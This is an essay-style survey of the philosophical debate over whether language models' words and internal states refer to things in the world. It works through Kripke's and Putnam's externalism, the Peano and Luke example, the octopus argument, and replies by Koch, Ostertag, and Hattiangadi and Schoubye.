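# Are language models' internal states about the world? Reference, causal contact and information

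## What it is for a word, a state or a thought to be about a thing

Aboutness is the relation between a word, a state or a thought and the thing it concerns. The name "Peano" concerns Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician who published axioms for arithmetic in 1889, and so does a historian's thought about Peano's years in Turin. Reference is the relation by which an expression or an internal state stands for a particular thing or kind. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what makes a name refer to one person rather than another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new case for this debate because they write fluently about people and places but learned to do so mainly from text written by people.

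In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt a contrast from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone at the picnic. Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved incompleteness (roughly, that no consistent and usable set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic), but the ants have said nothing, true or false. A picnicker can read the trail as a sentence, but then the picnicker supplies the meaning.

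Luke's mistake is good evidence that his word "Peano" refers. If it stood for whoever proved incompleteness, his message would be true. The message is false, so the word stands for someone else, namely Peano. If a language model produced the same sentence, its output might be a meaningful falsehood, like Luke's, or it might only look like one, as the ants' trail does.

In everyday speech, "about" is looser than this. Someone could fairly say that Luke's message is about arithmetic, or about his coursework. *Singular Representation* (Openshaw 2018) takes a narrower use from Gilbert Ryle, in which a sentence is about a thing if it contains an expression whose significance depends on its referring to that thing. The dispute over language models mostly concerns this narrower sense.

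### Four questions about one sentence

Luke does several things at once when he sends his message, and the question whether a model is "like Luke" runs them together. For a model that outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they come apart as follows:

- Do the model's words refer? That is, does the string "Peano" in the output stand for Peano?
- Does the model refer? A speaker who uses a name picks somebody out by using it, and philosophers call this speaker reference.
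- Do the model's internal states refer? Something inside the machine led to the word "Peano", and that something may or may not stand for the man.
- Does the model think about Peano?

A photocopy of Luke's message contains a word that refers to Peano, but no one thinks the photocopier has referred to him. What a word refers to can also differ from what its speaker refers to. If a gallery visitor mistakes a portrait of Gödel for one of Peano and says that Peano looks tired, the name refers to Peano, but the visitor is talking about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen restrict their case to word reference for this reason. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against even this restricted claim.

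Whether a model's internal states are about anything is a separate question from whether its words are. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's states and outputs have intrinsic meaning, which they define as meaning that does not depend on interpretation by outside agents such as human readers. One can accept that the name's long history makes the output word "Peano" refer to him, and still hold that the state which produced it tracks only which words tend to follow which. A state could also stand for Peano when his name appears nowhere in the exchange. For example, a model asked whether the man who published the 1889 axioms was Italian might use such a state to answer "yes".

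An internal state can be about a thing without the system thinking about that thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states can be about the world, but they expressly decline to conclude that models understand language or have minds. Human vision supports their caution, since states early in the visual system stand for edges and contrasts that the person seeing them never thinks about.

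Different evidence bears on each question. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, discusses the meaning of outputs, internal representation, and attitudes such as belief as separate topics. Whether output words refer depends largely on one's theory of reference and on where the training text came from. To find out what an internal state represents, researchers have to record the model's internal activity, alter it and see how the output changes. Answering one of these last two questions does not settle the other.

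### Singular and descriptive thought

"Thinking about Peano" is ambiguous between two kinds of thought. In Openshaw's examples, Alice looks at Leonard the cat and judges that he is hungry, and at another time she thinks about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was. Her thought about Leonard is a singular thought, which is about one particular thing, while the other is descriptive and concerns whatever fits the description, if anything does.

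If another cat had been the first born at sea, Alice's descriptive thought would have been about that cat instead. If no cat had ever been born at sea, she could have had the same thought, but it would have been about nothing. By contrast, the truth of her judgement about Leonard depends on Leonard's stomach in any circumstances, and on the usual view she could not have made that judgement if Leonard had never existed.

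If Luke thinks that whoever proved incompleteness must have been clever, his thought is descriptively about Gödel, a man he may never have heard of. If he has a singular thought that Peano must have been clever, that thought is about Peano. It is disputed whether Luke knows enough to have such a thought. Bertrand Russell held that one cannot make a judgement about a thing without knowing which thing it is, which is now called Russell's Principle, and Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel.

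A name can refer even when its user has no singular thought about its bearer. The philosopher David Kaplan imagined naming the first child of the twenty-second century "Newman 1". In 1969 he did not accept that such a ceremony could give him beliefs about that child. As Openshaw recounts, he later allowed that the name would refer, but suggested that grasping a thought about the child also takes some knowledge of the person. So the name "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano even if nothing inside the model amounts to a thought about him in particular. The model might have only descriptions, which concern whoever satisfies them, or only statistics about words. A single correct sentence about Peano does not show whether the model has a singular thought about him, only descriptions, or only statistics.

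### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. The model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). An unusual surname may be split in the same way, so a name need not correspond to any single item in the model.

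The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. At each layer, a mechanism called attention then updates the vector by mixing in information from other tokens, with more from those most relevant in the context. In "Peano published his axioms in Turin, and he taught there", attention can bring information from "Peano" into the vector for "he". Linguists would say that "he" refers back to "Peano", but this is a link between two words, and the dispute is about whether anything in the model refers to the man himself.

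The vectors that the model computes as it processes a text are its activations. "Internal state" can mean either an activation or the stored weights. The weights make activations possible, but after training they stay the same whether the model is processing a biography of Peano or a recipe for soup. An activation occurs on one occasion, in response to one text, so it is the more natural candidate for something that stands for Peano on that occasion.

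Training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next, which Millière and Buckner write as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that did come next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions over trillions of words, "Peano" becomes a likely continuation of "the Italian mathematician Giuseppe". This stage trains the model to predict the text whether or not the text is true, so if a training document contains Luke's sentence, the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat Luke's mistake.

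The first stage of training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, first on examples of good responses to requests and then on people's rankings of its answers. During fine-tuning, a false answer about Peano can count against the model even if many documents contain it. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the first stage that predicting tokens is all a model ever does, because fine-tuning also shapes the model and the target used to train a system doesn't fully describe the resulting system.

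When someone uses the model, it starts from a prompt, the text that a user or a surrounding program supplies. It produces a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. When it writes about Peano, it can therefore draw on both the weights set during training and whatever the prompt contains.

### The causal route from Peano to an output

Coelho Mollo and Millière return to an older worry about machines and meaning, raised by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to further entries, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

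The dictionary case is about getting from symbols to things, but there is also a causal route from things to symbols. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes the chain: things and events shape what people do, what people do shapes their language, language shapes the training data, training shapes the weights, and the weights shape activations and outputs. Peano, for example, lectured and published in Turin. Colleagues read him and wrote about him by name. Textbook authors relied on those colleagues, encyclopedia editors relied on the textbooks, and some of this writing ended up on web pages that a developer collected. Training on each passage containing "Peano" changed the weights slightly. Years later, when somebody types a question about the foundations of arithmetic, the weights and the prompt together produce a pattern of activation, and the model outputs "Peano".

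In a blog post on the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that text "bears the world's imprint", and they point out that people learn much of what they know in similar ways, including what they know about quarks and ancient cities. They also concede a substantial difference. A person who learns about quarks from books has seen and handled many other things, whereas a text-only model depends on people's contact with the world for everything.

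A causal connection to Peano does little by itself to establish that an activation is about him. An activation that leads a model to output "Peano" has many other causes, including the program that collected the web pages, the printers who set the textbooks, and Gödel, whose work fills the same textbooks. Nobody thinks the activation is about the printers, so we need a theory of reference to determine which causes count. On Saul Kripke's view, for instance, the relevant link is the chain of uses leading back to the occasion when somebody gave Peano his name.

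The route has also grown more complicated. Anthropic trained its model Claude Fable 5 partly on synthetic data, meaning text and other material that other models had generated. Some of what such a model learns about Peano may therefore have passed from human writers through an earlier model.

The leading models are also no longer trained only on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video alongside text and code in the first-stage training data. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a November 2026 model, the model can work from detailed images, use software tools and operate a computer, and it scored 64.9 per cent on a test of simulated robotics, up from its predecessor's 27.6. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention systems that go further, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of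 a robot's bodily states and movements.

These additions open shorter routes to an object. A photograph of Peano was formed by light from his face, so a model that processes it has a connection to him that doesn't pass through anyone's description. A web search can bring a page about him into the prompt after training, when the model is answering. A camera or sensor can connect a model to an object that is present at the time, but Peano died in 1932, so only records of him remain. A shorter route may still not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that takes in images could represent only patterns of pixels if it had the wrong training history, and that a text-only model with the right history could represent the world.

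Search and tools also make it harder to say which thing refers. A current system may combine one or more models with a search engine, a store of notes and a program that selects the next step. Suppose one model in such a system looks up Peano's birthplace and saves it to a file, and an hour later a second model copies it into an answer. If any state is about Peano, it might belong to either model or to the whole system over that hour. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open which of these bears the content.

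## The view that a word's causal history is enough

A text-only model is trained on text containing Peano's name but has no direct contact with Peano, and many researchers have concluded that its words cannot be about him. The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker wants to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains intents. They argue that because intents concern things outside language, a learner who receives only the expressions cannot work out the intents paired with them.

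They illustrate the point with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A finds this meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful reply.

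Part of this argument is a prediction about behaviour, which later models have cast doubt on. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond bare form, such as text paired with photographs, and current models have been trained on plenty of such data. Advice is also a poor test of reference, because B's word "bear" would still have stood for bears if B had panicked and sent A a useless answer.

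The prediction assumes that forms alone cannot lead to the things they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this can mean two things. It can mean that a system given only forms could not learn which things the forms stand for, as Bender and Koller argue, or that the system's words do not stand for those things at all. The first could be true without the second. People often refer to things they could not identify, and two philosophers built a theory of reference on this fact around 1970.

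### Names and ignorance

In his 1970 Princeton lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke attacked a theory of names that he traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On that theory, a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, and the name refers to the one object that has most of them, perhaps with some properties counting for more than others. If no single object has most of them, the name refers to nothing. A speaker who uses "Peano" to refer to Peano would therefore need a description that fits only him.

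Kripke's first examples are speakers who know too little about a person to describe him uniquely. A passer-by asked about Richard Feynman may say he is "a physicist or something", which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, but the passer-by is still referring to Feynman when using his name.

Other speakers have a description that fits the wrong person. Many people know just one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt's death. On the description theory, these people would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel", which Kripke thinks is plainly wrong.

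Kripke invented that story, but he also gave a real example, Peano. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered the axioms named after him. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited Dedekind in a footnote which later readers ignored. If the description theory were right, these people would be referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano", and what they say would be true. In fact they are referring to Peano, and their belief about him is false.

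A defender could change the description to "the man most people credit with the axioms". Kripke gives two replies. First, if the news about Dedekind spread and one speaker missed it, that speaker's "Peano" would start referring to Dedekind because of what other people had learned, which is absurd. Second, the new description is circular. People can credit Peano with something only if they can already refer to him, so their crediting him can't be what makes reference possible.

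Kripke replaced descriptions with a causal-historical chain. Parents name a baby, they talk about the baby to friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches somebody who has never met its bearer. The first naming usually happens in the presence of the thing, but it can also use a description. Urbain Le Verrier, for example, may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of others. After the naming, the actual chain determines what a speaker refers to, whatever the speaker believes about it. Someone who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if they misremember getting the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

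Kripke called this a better picture rather than a theory, because he could not say exactly which chains count. A chain links "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to the saint. A teacher might tell a class that "George Smith" squared the circle, taking the name from a neighbour, but it is doubtful that the pupils would then believe anything about the neighbour. Kripke also thought that a hearer must intend to use a name as the person they heard it from did, a condition that critics of reference in models often cite. His examples matter for a model because its training text contains many names that writers took from real people and gave to characters and pets. A causal route from Peano to the string "Peano" is therefore not enough unless the name kept its reference along the way.

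### Water, elms and experts

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) made a similar case for words other than names, such as "water". He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain has a different chemical make-up, which he calls XYZ. People there call this liquid "water", and nobody could tell it from ours without chemistry. In 1750, before that chemistry existed, an English speaker called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Since the two men were alike inside, Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" and that the difference must come from the liquid around them, which each community had pointed to and talked about.

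No expert in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam's other well-known case depends on experts. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because he relied on other members of his community who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, sell and wear gold, but only some of them need to be able to test it. Some words, he wrote, are more like a steamship, which needs a crew, than a hammer, which one person can use.

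Semantic externalism is the general view that factors outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to. It has become close to orthodox. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now".

### From Luke to a model

Luke, the logic student who texts that Peano proved incompleteness, is an extreme case of the kind of speaker Kripke describes. In Mandelkern and Linzen's full version of the story, he first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article that read "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantive belief about Peano is therefore false. Mandelkern and Linzen also suppose that both Peano and Gödel went by the name Georg Kreisel in their lifetimes. Luke would then be wrong even to infer that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but he would still be referring to Peano.

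Suppose a model trains on the same article and outputs the same sentence. The sceptic objects that the model has received only forms, and that no arrangement of forms determines what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that arrangement alone doesn't determine this, but they deny that the model has received only forms. People wrote its training text while using words to refer, and those uses have histories that lead back to Peano. The model has no access to these histories, but Luke also lacks access to his, and he is wrong about where it leads.

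Luke refers to Peano even though he has no experience of him, has no true substantive belief about him and cannot tell him from Gödel. Reference therefore requires none of these things, so a model's lack of them cannot by itself show that its words don't refer. However, this argument does not show that the words do refer.

Luke also differs from a language model in that he has met people and tried to prove things. Mandelkern and Linzen try to address this difference with another thought experiment. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring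 to Peano. The case is good evidence that someone this isolated can still refer to things. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and that may be why we so readily accept that he refers to Peano.

On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a model's ability to refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" lead back to him. They leave open whether models do belong to one. In favour of membership, they note that chatbots speak and interact in ordinary ways, and so look much more like Luke than like the ants. They admit that this is only a first impression, and the octopus would have made the same impression until the bear arrived.

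Mandelkern and Linzen then answer some objections. One is that members of a linguistic community may have to be ready to draw certain inferences. For example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still infer from "this is an elm" that it is a tree. If there is such a requirement, models seem well placed to meet it, because it concerns links between words, which are what they learn best. Another objection is that a model might belong to many communities at once because its training text is so varied, which could leave it unclear what some of its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

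It is harder to say whether a model has the intentions that reference might require. Requiring a speaker to intend "Peano" to stand for whoever fits their beliefs about him would be too strong, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is an implicit intention to follow the community's use, such as a small child has. Mandelkern and Linzen do not decide whether a model could have even this intention, and Gary Ostertag has argued that it could not.

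### Training in place of intention

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that the names in a model's output refer even if the model has no intentions. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that people do. He reasons that if the names refer on that assumption, dropping the assumption can only strengthen the case. He discusses what the words refer to, not what the model might refer to by using them.

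Koch divides Kripke's account into how a name's reference is fixed and how it is transmitted. A text-only model cannot point at a baby and name it, although Koch thinks the model could coin a name by giving a description. This limitation hardly matters for "Peano", because other people fixed the name's reference long ago and the model only has to inherit it.

Koch argues that to inherit a name, a speaker must do something that secures continuity between earlier uses and their own. Kripke's requirement that the speaker intend to keep the name's reference serves this purpose, since it excludes someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark. But Koch thinks people need this intention only when they first pick up a name. Afterwards they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. A system without intentions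 cannot decide to do that. On this view, a model therefore needs a source of continuity only when it borrows the name, which happens in the first stage of training.

Koch appeals here to a reference-sustaining mechanism. Training on next-token prediction adjusts a model until it applies words as the writers of its training text applied them, so the system's design plays the role that an intention plays in a person. Koch notes that developers could instead train a system to depart from human usage.

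Much depends on what counts as applying a word in the same way. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching the pattern of words around "Peano", and Koch treats matching that pattern as enough to preserve what the name refers to. If the training texts also mention a cat called Peano, the model picks up both uses, and something about the particular occasion has to select one of them. A user can also introduce a new use by telling a chatbot that her aardvark is called Peano, and the chatbot will use the name accordingly. Koch can accommodate this because he allows a model to pick up a name from a user's message, though the new reference normally lasts only as long as the chat.

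Koch's conclusion does not depend on Kripke's version of the causal theory. Gareth Evans objected that a name can change its bearer without anyone intending it, as "Madagascar" did when it passed from part of the African mainland to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Michael Devitt similarly held that a name refers to the object that causally grounds the thoughts behind a speaker's use of it. Both theories mention mental states, which Koch has assumed that models lack, so he replaces these states with statistical data about the words that surround a name. On his adaptation of Evans, a model's "Peano" refers to the dominant source of the information that the human writers associated with "Peano". The adaptation works, but it makes the name's reference depend almost entirely on the human writers.

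Koch extends the argument from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, words that apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples. With "water", the samples are portions of a liquid, and anything that is the same liquid counts as water. People introduced such words by pointing to samples, and the words then passed from speaker to speaker as names do, so a model can inherit them in the same way. Paradigm terms include words for natural kinds such as gold, tigers and electrons. Following Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch adds words for social kinds, such as "money", "woman" and the basketball position "point guard". The theory requires only that the samples belong to a reasonably objective type, whether or not anyone can define it.

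### Words with no object at the end of the chain

Some words have a history that does not lead back to an object. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, argue that "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to concepts, which organise information from people's knowledge, actions and bodily states. Words such as "here" and "now" raise a different problem, because what they refer to depends on the speaker's situation and no earlier use can settle it. It is unclear what place a model's "here" would refer to. Baggio and Murphy accept that the causal argument covers an important class of words, mainly names and natural-kind terms, but complain that Mandelkern and Linzen never state this limit.

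They are right about the limit. Koch's paradigm terms extend it a little, since "democracy" might work like "money" if the states that people call democracies share an objective type. This is harder to believe of "love" or "mathematics", and no causal chain could give "here" its reference. But none of this affects "Peano". Luke's "here" doesn't get its reference from a chain either, and nobody infers from this that his "Peano" fails to refer.

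Baggio and Murphy also object that models work with tokens, which need not match the units of language that have histories. The GPT-4 tokeniser cuts "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and the second is not an English word. This objection seems weak, because Luke's phone breaks his message into bits, which have no history of referring to anything, and the message still refers to the same things when it arrives.

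Their more fundamental objection is to externalism itself. On their internalist view, words are instructions to a mind, and only people with intentions and models of the world refer to anything. They argue that Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and that she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke meant something. They add that, for all she knows, a virus on the phone produced the text. But this example seems to support externalism. If she found out that a virus had produced the text, she would stop thinking that Luke had made a claim about Peano, and her reason would be where the words came from.

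Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to check what models produce. If a model writes a biography of Peano that includes "Peano taught in Bologna", that sentence ought to be false, and not just on some reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that a model's outputs can be about the same subject matter as a person's without referring to it. But sharing a subject matter doesn't make a sentence false. The Peano sentence is false because one particular man did not teach in Bologna, and it is hard to see how its falsity could depend on him unless "Peano" stands for him.

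### Public words and internal states

The causal argument therefore makes a good case that the name "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. But its premises are about public words, such as the name that somebody gave Peano and speakers passed on. Nobody has used a pattern of activation to name something or passed one on to another speaker. Likewise, when a photocopier reproduces Luke's message, nobody supposes that the pattern of charge inside the machine is about Peano.

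Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that has learned only from photographs of ant trails which happen to spell English sentences, but which is as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. We can extend the case by supposing that the trails match Wikipedia letter for letter and that developers train two identical systems in the same way, one on each set of text. The two models would end up with the same weights, and the same prompt would produce the same activations in both. On the causal-historical view, "Peano" would refer to Peano in the output of one and to nothing in the output of the other. An externalist can accept this result, since the case is a version of Twin Earth with models in place of the Oscars, although Baggio and Murphy take the ant-trail model to be an embarrassment for externalists. But the externalist must also accept that the difference in reference depends on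 something outside the models, which nobody could find by examining their activations.

An externalist might say that history also determines what the activations are about. This is possible but needs further argument. On Kripke's account of naming, a name refers to its bearer through one particular chain of uses that leads back to the bearer. An activation has many causes, and nothing in the account picks out one of them as what the activation is about.

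Rhee accepts the externalist argument about words but thinks it leaves out something inside the model. A chain of uses may explain why "Paris" in an output is connected with a city, but not how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas or uses the right facts in each context. Rhee thinks this requires a structured set of associations, inferences and corrections, which training must somehow turn into stable numerical relations in the weights and activations. The word alone can refer without any of this structure. If one model had memorised a single false sentence about Peano and another could answer detailed questions about his life, both would output his name, and the name would have the same history in each case.

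## The view that history needs an intention to pick out the referent

In Kripke's account of the chain of uses, whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. Suppose that a woman hears about the mathematician Peano in a lecture and gives his name to her pet aardvark. When she says "Peano is hungry" that evening, she is talking about the aardvark, even though her use of the name depends on an unbroken causal history that runs back through the lecturer and the textbooks to the mathematician. That history is not enough to make her word refer to him, because she did not intend to go on using the name as the lecturer did.

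In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag points out that Kripke carefully avoided causal vocabulary when he described how reference passes from one speaker to the next. On Ostertag's reading, a student's "Peano" refers to Peano because the person who taught her the name used it for Peano and she intends to refer to the same man. Putnam held a similar view about words such as "water". Millière and Buckner note that he thought a speaker must intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do.

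Luke, who believes only that Peano proved incompleteness, presumably has an intention of this kind, so his case doesn't show that a name could refer without one. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two claims in the older theory of Frege and Russell, that names refer because speakers think of things and that thinking of a thing requires some way of working out which thing it is. Kripke's ignorant speakers are evidence against the second claim. But Luke may still be thinking of Peano without being able to identify him, unlike a model that had no thoughts at all.

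### Water and oxygen

Ostertag argues that reference is hard to explain by history alone, even for words that, unlike the aardvark's name, never leave their original chain. He criticizes what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's history makes it refer without the help of beliefs or intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen do not commit to this view, but they present it as a promising way to show that models' words refer.

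Ostertag tests the view with the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation. On this account, someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else. A good answer has to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan didn't, that explains why he got paresis and they did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it. But if José had also had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis would no longer explain why he got paresis and José did not.

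The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because H₂O is part of that history and XYZ isn't. But history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever pointed to contained oxygen, so oxygen is in the history of the word wherever H₂O is. Likewise, if two men both had untreated syphilis, it doesn't explain why only one of them developed paresis.

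Ostertag tries several repairs on the externalist's behalf. One traces our use of "water" back to H₂O, but it traces back to oxygen as well. More detail about the first naming doesn't help, since oxygen was present then too. Another repair appeals to experts. Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H₂O, but whenever H₂O is present, so is oxygen.

The externalist could then say that chemists reserve "water" for pure samples of H₂O, and not for pure samples of oxygen. This would separate the two substances, but it is false, because chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water. If the externalist counts only what chemists say in scientific conversation, ordinary speakers must somehow defer to those uses and ignore the requests for drinks, and it is hard to see how they could do this without beliefs or intentions. Chemists' scientific usage varies too. Ostertag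 cites the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who observes that a chemist filling a warm water bath will accept any ordinary mixture of isotopes, but that her colleagues would interpret the same request for water differently in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

An externalist could also reject the test, arguing that an explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O need not answer every question of the form "why H₂O rather than something else?" Ostertag replies that he doesn't need Lipton's theory, because once everyone knows that the word also traces back to oxygen, saying that it traces back to H₂O doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O. This seems right, and the same problem arises for other words, since every effect has many causes. When Peano's parents named him, the baby was present, but so were his face and his blanket. Something has to select one of these as what the name stands for.

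The oxygen problem shows that intentions, or something that serves the same function, must enter a word's history somewhere, but not that the latest user of the word must have them. The people who first used "water" presumably meant the liquid in front of them. Oxygen is not that liquid, although the liquid contains it, so their intentions could exclude oxygen even though they knew no chemistry. One can still ask what made their thoughts about the liquid, but once the word has its reference, later speakers only have to preserve it. Nobody expects Luke, for example, to distinguish Peano from Peano's face before he sends his message.

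A model that takes over "water" from human writers faces the aardvark problem instead, because something has to make its use a continuation of theirs. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, again attributes this to the model's design. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other people's usage, but he has doubts about both.

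### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. On their view, a model's outputs have no meaning, so its "Peano" refers to nobody.

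They begin their defence of the claim about intentions with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners assume she means that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her word "bat" stood for the animal because she meant the animal, even though the situation favoured the other reading.

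Other sentences leave more open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres, but only if the speaker is comparing him with children his age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention settles such questions, and that without one there is no fact about what the sentence expressed.

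Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even words that are neither ambiguous nor sensitive to context need more than their form to have a meaning, because no string of letters has a meaning by itself. Any string could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and convention determines what it means in an actual one. "Boot", for example, can mean the storage space of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. To use the word with either meaning, a speaker has to rely on one set of conventions, which in their view requires beliefs about what words mean and an intention to communicate. They think the intention is not sufficient, because someone talking to Canadians in Toronto can't use "boot" to mean part of a car if she has no reason to expect them to understand it that way.

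One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples weakens this premise. Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. They accept that the speaker's intention, not Sita's, determines what she has reported, but they consider such uses rare. That may be true of people, but a model that reproduces what human writers wrote about Peano could be in Sita's position most of the time.

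The intentions they require are also fairly undemanding, and a speaker need not be able to put them into words. On their account, Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the equipment, and she implicitly intends "bat" to stand for the animal if her thought about the animal explains why she says the word. Similarly, someone who learns Peano's name from a web page acquires a concept of Peano. If she later gives the name to a pet aardvark, she acquires a separate concept of the aardvark, which explains what she says about it.

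Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model can't meet even this condition:

- Because tokens need not match meaningful units of language, they argue, the model loses information about which parts of a text have meanings.
- The letters of "bat" receive the same vector whether the text concerns mammals or sport.
- The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans. They conclude that it has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode sentences or the brain activity of a fish.
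- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs that result would be about correlations between tokens.
- Models choose their output partly at random. When Sita chooses between ways of answering a question, all the options express the same thought, but the tokens from which a model selects need have no content in common.

The claim about "bat" bears most directly on their own test, but it is true only of the vector that enters the network, before attention brings in the surrounding text. The activations that lead a model to output "bat" after a question about flying mammals will differ from those that lead to the same word after a question about cricket. This difference alone doesn't show that the model has two concepts, because it might reflect only the nearby words. But even though both uses start from one vector, the model could still have separate states for the animal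 and the equipment, and researchers can investigate whether it does and whether those states explain its choice of words.

The remaining reasons are less persuasive. The brain also uses much the same kind of electrical signal for speech and for smell, and no signal is labelled as linguistic. What a model learns may go beyond its training task, as Millière and Buckner warned. Asked who proved incompleteness, a model can answer "Gödel" on one run and "Peano" on the next because of random selection. This is evidence that the model has no stable belief about the proof, but both names could still refer.

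### Their answer to externalists

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are externalists. They agree that a speaker can refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature, but they deny that this makes intentions unnecessary. In their view, a speaker in contact with a community that uses "Peano" for Peano defers to that community only if the speaker also intends to, at least implicitly, as Kripke's condition requires.

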